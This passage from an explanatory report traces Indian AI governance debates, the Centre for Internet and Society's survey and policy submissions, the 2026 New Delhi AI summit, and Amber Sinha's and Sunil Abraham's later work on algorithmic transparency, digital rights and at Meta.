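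Doctors had little part in building the systems. Only 26 percent of the technology companies worked with doctors on AI, while 78 percent worked with other technology companies. Of the medical professionals, 55 percent regularly gave feedback on the AI they used, and only 40 percent of those gave it directly to the developer. Among the medical institutions, 74 percent got AI from external vendors and 11 percent had developed some themselves.

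Only 7 percent of the technology companies reported regular security audits and vulnerability assessments of their AI systems. Interviewees used the word "audit" for anything from a data check to a regulator's inspection. Sengupta and colleagues recommended common standards for audits, better Indian data and closer collaboration between doctors and developers. They also suggested amending existing regulations to cover AI while the debate over a general AI law continued.

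These percentages describe the people surveyed, not Indian health care as a whole. The agency looked for people who already knew about AI, and respondents reported on their own practices and may have overstated them, which makes the low figure for security audits more striking. The study also includes little about patients, because the researchers could not find any patient groups focused on medical AI to involve.

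In March 2025 Aparna Bhatnagar and Amrita Sengupta published an essay on generative AI in universities. The abstract on the Centre for Internet and Society's *Internet Governance Blog* lists personalised learning and help with research among the benefits. Bhatnagar and Sengupta were concerned that students would rely on the software instead of thinking for themselves, lose critical skills and absorb biases from its training data. They used theories of education and knowledge to examine these concerns, assessed the AI policies of institutions and governments, and made recommendations. They did not measure whether AI harms students' learning.

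Hasan is not a named author of either work, and no statement on AI by Hasan has turned up.

### The 2025 comments on AI governance

CIS's last major intervention on AI was an official submission to MeitY. A subcommittee that the ministry set up in November 2023 published a report on 6 January 2025 about how India should govern AI. The public had until 27 February to comment, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Report on AI governance guidelines* (2025). CIS posted its response, *The Centre for Internet and Society's comments and recommendations* by Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025), on 6 March, in the same week as its comments on the data protection rules. Sinha here is Anubha Sinha, a staff member, not the former director.

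| The subcommittee's proposal | CIS's response |
|---|---|
| Principles that draw on those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, including "digital by design" governance | Compare other sets of principles first. Putting digital services first could exclude many people in India. |
| A technical secretariat, probably inside MeitY, with officials from other departments and experts from industry | Protect its officials' independence, limit the share of industry experts, disclose their affiliations and consider members from civil society. |
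| A database of AI incidents, to learn which risks are real | Assess risks before anyone uses a system. Start with risks that researchers have already documented, and open the database to researchers and civil society. |
| Voluntary commitments by industry to be transparent | Add audits, so that companies take responsibility as well as disclose information. |
| Technology that helps to enforce the rules, which the government calls a "techno-legal" approach | First find out how existing laws apply to AI and whether regulators can enforce them. |
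| Measures for a planned Digital India Act | Say what has happened to the Act, since it might replace the law on which much of the report relies. |

The government favoured light regulation, arguing that existing laws could deal with AI for the time being. The Centre for Internet and Society cited remarks to this effect in January 2025 by S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, who also said the ministry was in no hurry to regulate AI. The subcommittee wanted better enforcement of current laws. It advised against giving the new bodies legal powers yet, because the government would first have to study gaps in the law and possible unintended effects. This argument is reasonable because AI changes fast, and a law passed too early may address the wrong harms.

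CIS agreed with part of the proposal and also wanted a study of existing laws before any new rules. Its main disagreement was about timing, because an incident database records harm that has already happened, and CIS wanted someone to look for risks before a hospital or ministry started using a system. A government could do both. CIS also doubted that public bodies would report incidents well, because they often buy AI from others and may not understand how it fails.

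CIS again argued for different rules in different sectors. An AI system that scores borrowers and one that diagnoses disease both make predictions, but they harm people in different ways and need different tests. CIS also warned that developers find general principles hard to apply without specifics. It cited a land records programme in Andhra Pradesh as an example of using technology for enforcement. The programme, which used blockchain, a shared digital ledger, had some success but weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

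CIS's evidence for audits was less convincing. It cited its health survey, in which 77 percent of institutions and 64 percent of technology companies said they had audited or evaluated their data privacy and security measures. The survey grouped audits with looser reviews and evaluations, so these figures do not show that many organisations audited their AI. The 7 percent from the same survey would have been better evidence for a requirement.

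On copyright, CIS's position was closer to that of AI developers. The subcommittee thought Indian law allowed very little training of AI on copyrighted works without permission. CIS said it was premature to presume that such training infringes copyright, arguing that a model does not use the works for their expression. It noted that Indian law allows fair use of most works for private purposes, including research. That exception does not clearly cover a company training a commercial product, and CIS also asked lawmakers to consider new exceptions.

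### The adopted guidelines and the delayed consultation

In July 2025, MeitY set up a committee to draft India's final AI governance guidelines, according to Lukmaan IAS's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a summary for civil service exam candidates. The government released the guidelines before the India AI Impact Summit. They set out seven principles for all sectors, beginning with trust and putting people first. The government said it did not need a general AI law at that stage.

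The guidelines thus kept the light approach of the January report. Their emphasis on people fits CIS's request for an approach centred on people's rights, but this does not show that CIS influenced them, because such principles are common around the world and other groups, including SFLC.in, had also sent in recommendations. Access Now's *Comments on the AI Governance Guidelines Development Report* (2025) called for a "proactive approach" in its first heading, which resembles CIS's wish to assess risks early. CIS's warning about general principles still applied to the guidelines. The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines* praised the ambition of the principles but criticised gaps in public consultation and regulation.

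The government's position changed in October 2026. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It would focus on safety, including the danger from deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). He said legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", with industry taking the main responsibility for the risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks of AI now justified a law, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported.

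The ministry did not publish the consultation paper that month. On 6 December, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

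## What Abraham and Sinha have argued since leaving

Neither Abraham nor Sinha has spoken for CIS since leaving. Sinha has since argued that governments and companies should have to explain their AI systems' decisions, and has criticised India's light approach to AI regulation. Abraham has since worked on data and technology policy for Facebook, now Meta.

### Public law as a model for AI

Sinha was a senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation from 2022 to 2024. His project there, "Knowing Without Seeing", looked for ways to help people understand opaque algorithms. He thought such understanding mattered more than access to information about the algorithms. He had begun this work at CIS. *Towards Algorithmic Transparency*, a June 2020 policy brief by Radhakrishnan and Sinha that Google and Facebook supported, took up the same subject, so he co-wrote at least one text on AI while he was director.

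In early 2024 Mozilla published three essays in which Sinha described a "public administration route" to algorithmic transparency, drawing on administrative law, which controls how public bodies use their powers. In the Mozilla Foundation's *Anatomy of Administrative Law*, he compared people delegating decisions to machines with parliaments delegating them to large, technical agencies. Outsiders find the machines and the agencies equally hard to understand, but courts have developed ways to hold the agencies to account, and he thought lawmakers could adapt those methods to AI.

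He argued that anyone designing a transparency rule must decide why people need the information, what to disclose, when, and to whom. Complete disclosure is rarely useful. Often an agency has to create a new document, such as a written statement of reasons, because its existing records would explain little. The agency may have to create it before acting, as with an impact assessment, or afterwards, as when the state tells people that it had put them under surveillance. A technical assessment may be useful to experts who can then explain it to the public.

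In the essay, Sinha also dismissed warnings that AI could cause human extinction as "fear mongering" that distracts from everyday harms. He mentioned a survey in which half of more than 700 academics and researchers put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or higher. He replied that AI systems are essentially statistical models, but that does not settle what such models can do. His case for giving reasons does not depend on this point.

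### The duties of officials

Sinha set out the duties of public bodies mainly in *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency, Part II*, using mostly English cases. English judges long resisted a general duty to give reasons, but they came to require reasons where withholding them would be unfair or a decision looked aberrant. Officials who must write down their reasons tend to decide more accurately, and courts can review their decisions. Sinha added that the state owes people an explanation out of respect, whatever else the explanation achieves.

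Officials must also consider the factors that the law makes relevant and ignore irrelevant ones. For example, a British home secretary set a 15-year term for two boys who, at age ten, had murdered two-year-old James Bulger. The courts overturned the decision because he had relied on public petitions. Judges seldom question how much weight an official gives to each relevant factor.

Finally, officials must use their own judgement where the law calls for it. An official who blindly follows a policy or instruction breaks this rule, and Sinha argued that the same should hold for someone who blindly follows an algorithm.

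He would let a public body delegate decisions to an AI system only if the system can meet defined transparency goals based on the duty to give reasons. With a simple model, such as a decision tree, the body can prepare explanations before it starts using the system and make them a condition of the supplier's contract. With a more complex model, it can explain a decision afterwards, if asked. If a model is too opaque to interpret, the system must at least give an official the input data, the type of model and the factors that probably led to the decision to check.

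Contracts matter because many public bodies buy their systems from companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* blames the secrecy around government AI as much on the law's treatment of private suppliers as on technical complexity. Sinha counts privatised public functions as public, so a ministry could not escape its duties by hiring a contractor.

English law already offers some support for his approach. Maxwell and Tomlinson describe a 2010 case, Savva, in which the Court of Appeal held that a London council had to publish and explain the mathematical tool it used to set personal care budgets. The court accepted that this would be a burden but said fairness required it. Judges can therefore apply the duty to give reasons to a calculation without a special AI law, though it is unclear from this case what they would do about a model that nobody can fully explain.

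### A refused claim

An automated system in the Indian state of Telangana has excluded thousands of people from food, income and housing support, according to Amnesty International's *India's AI Impact Summit Fails to Rein in Destructive Practices* (2026). Such a system could, for example, refuse a widow's claim for food rations because it has confused her with a car owner with a similar name.

Under Sinha's approach, the welfare office must tell the widow that it refused her claim because she owns a car. An official must also be able to see the record the system used and the factors that probably affected its decision. Car ownership may well be relevant under the scheme's rules, so the official cannot reject the decision by calling it irrelevant. But the record shows that the car belongs to someone else, so the official can overrule the system. If the official approves whatever the system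 recommends, the office has failed to use its own judgement. The widow can challenge the refusal in court, and she knows from the written reason which fact to dispute.

Sinha's argument about public bodies rests on the state's duty to respect fundamental rights, and in *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency, Part III* he accepted that this reasoning does not cover private companies. A bank that used similar software to refuse someone a loan would not owe the applicant what a public body would under administrative law. For private companies, he therefore turned to the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses. The Act treats loan scoring and the sorting of job applications as high-risk, even when a private company does them.

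The Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. Sinha pointed out that researchers do not agree on what "interpretable" means, and proposed using the duty to give reasons as the standard. Before a company uses a high-risk system, he would require the following:

- The system is interpretable enough for the company to give reasons, as a public body would.
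- If the system is too opaque for this, it flags the input data, type of model and likely factors for a person to check.
- Its design allows a person to supervise it.
- The supervisor gets enough information to verify each decision independently.

The bank would thus need a loan officer who could check the refusal and overrule it. This is stricter than Abraham's 2019 draft, which would have let the bank certify its own compliance. Sinha adopted the word "users" from the draft Act, where it meant the organisations that operate a system, such as the bank, rather than the people it affects. Sinha did not define the word, so it is unclear whether it means the bank or the borrower, although a duty to give reasons makes little sense unless the borrower receives them.

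### Can an explanation after the fact be trusted?

An explanation produced after a decision may not show how the model reached it. As the Harvard computer scientist Hima Lakkaraju said in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, "If a model is a black box, it's not explaining itself". Sinha recommended a method with this weakness. It builds a simple model that behaves similarly to a complex one for a single decision. People can understand the simple model, but it is only an approximation. A bank's software might report that it refused a loan because of low income when the applicant's neighbourhood, which can be a proxy for caste, mattered more. The loan officer would then approve a plausible but wrong reason.

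Sinha answered that the person checking should not take the explanation on trust. They need to know the subject, see the data and be free to reject the result. He also cited an experiment in which a model scored well in testing but relied on features that would not be reliable elsewhere. Explanations of single predictions let an expert notice such features, so even an imperfect explanation can reveal that a model made a prediction for a bad reason.

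This answer works well for the ration claim, because an official can find out who owns a car. It works less well for the loan, because no record can confirm in advance whether the widow will repay, which is what the bank's model predicts. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reported that explanations can also make people trust a system too much. Sinha recognised that supervisors may defer to the machine and wanted companies to train them, but training cannot make a misleading explanation accurate. He conceded in a footnote that human checks may undermine businesses that use AI to save labour. He did not propose a stricter law that would allow only fully explainable models for such decisions.

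### India's AI summit

In March 2025, after India won the right to host the next global AI summit, Sinha (2025) predicted in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit* that the government would focus the event on innovation, investment and access to AI while "evading scrutiny of its low-rights legal environment". He cited health care and facial recognition as areas where India had been slow to govern AI. He also expected the government to show off Aadhaar and its other digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems on which many services run. But he also saw an opportunity for India to draw attention to open-source AI and to languages that AI handles badly.

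The summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026, and he was largely right about its emphasis. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the government expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Companies voluntarily committed to publish anonymised information on how people use their AI and to test it better in under-represented languages. The second commitment matched one of Sinha's hopes. Perrigo (2026) wrote in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the event was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, and that India promoted its digital public infrastructure there.

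The summit's declaration also fits his prediction about rights. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, covers access to AI, skills, science, energy and security, and relies on voluntary measures. It does not mention human rights, privacy or surveillance.

This does not prove that India set out to avoid scrutiny. The declaration's 89 endorsers included the United States, China and Russia, and a text all three could accept was unlikely to contain much about surveillance. The American official Michael Kratsios said at the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Hosting also brought India some criticism it might otherwise have avoided. Amnesty International said the summit had "papered over" human rights concerns and pointed to India's use of facial recognition and automated welfare systems.

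Sinha (2026) published *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* on 18 February, before the declaration came out. He called the summit a success at attracting investment but thought its promise to "democratise" AI was too narrow. He argued that the government wanted more data and computing power for Indian companies but did little to protect people from those companies or from the state. He described India's AI governance guidelines as about as light as regulation could be.

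Sinha also criticised India's data protection law as "highly inadequate". Officials had long promised an Indian "third way" in digital policy, different from American and European approaches. He liked the ambition, because rules from rich countries often work badly where the state has fewer resources. He saw some promise in personal data stores, a technical approach to protecting privacy, but only alongside strong legal protections. He argued that the government had instead weakened privacy principles and kept returning to digital public infrastructure built around Aadhaar, which it expected to serve both surveillance and privacy.

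The lost opportunity in Sinha's title was an alliance in which middle powers could share resources and markets to depend less on American and Chinese AI. During the summit, India instead joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Perrigo that other countries had little leverage because almost all of the most advanced AI is developed in the United States and China. Sinha meant his proposal to address that weakness, but he did not explain how the countries would pay for it or who would build the systems.

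In April, Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) cited his article and agreed that talk of democratic AI had hidden a more selective reality. It reported that the summit was open to the public and recorded 600,000 participants, but that the main discussions sidelined civil society groups. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

### Sinha at European Digital Rights

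In May 2025, European Digital Rights (EDRi) announced in *Welcoming our new Executive Director Amber Sinha* (2025) that Sinha would become its executive director in the last quarter of the year. He was to succeed Claire Fernandez, who had led the Brussels-based network for seven years. In an accompanying statement, he promised to bring "a global perspective to current European debates" and said people were suffering from "digital authoritarianism, surveillance and control".

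EDRi highlighted two of his works on India. One is a paper on what the EU could learn from Indian experiments in data governance, whereas his Mozilla essays had presented EU law as a model for others. The other is a chapter on caste and surveillance in the *Cambridge Handbook of Race and Surveillance*. Its title asserts that digital governance in India "has legitimised caste discrimination", a more serious charge than the security failures he documented at CIS in 2017.

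He led EDRi when he wrote his 2026 article on the summit, but he published it under his own name in Tech Policy Press, where he is a contributing editor. It is not an official EDRi position.

### Abraham at Meta

Abraham joined Facebook India in 2020 as public policy director for data economy and emerging technologies, according to The Sunil Abraham Project. By September 2025 he led Meta India's work with outside groups on privacy, consumer protection and AI, according to a magazine profile reproduced in *Policy 50* on his website. He still works on some of the subjects he covered at CIS, but for a company that India's data protection law regulates.

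Four years before Facebook hired him, it was at the centre of a major dispute over Indian internet policy. Its Free Basics programme offered free access to a small set of websites, while users would pay for the rest. Facebook promoted it as a way to bring poor people online when only about a quarter of Indians used the internet. Opponents said it violated net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all content alike, and would give the poor an inferior internet. India's telecoms regulator blocked the programme in February 2016.

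Pranesh Prakash, then CIS's policy director, thought the regulator had gone too far. He told Sathian (2016) that it had used "a sledgehammer rather than a scalpel" by banning all price differences between online services, including harmless ones. He also argued that the government now had an obligation to provide free internet access itself. This was Prakash's own opinion and is not evidence of Abraham's, but it shows that senior people at CIS did not all support the ban. Abraham's later move was therefore not simply a case of an anti-Facebook organisation's leader changing sides.

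Abraham's move to Meta created a conflict of interest, because he now has a professional reason not to press for the competition measures in his 2019 draft. His statements on Meta's behalf about data, open-source AI or regulation are evidence of the company's position, but only weak evidence of his own.
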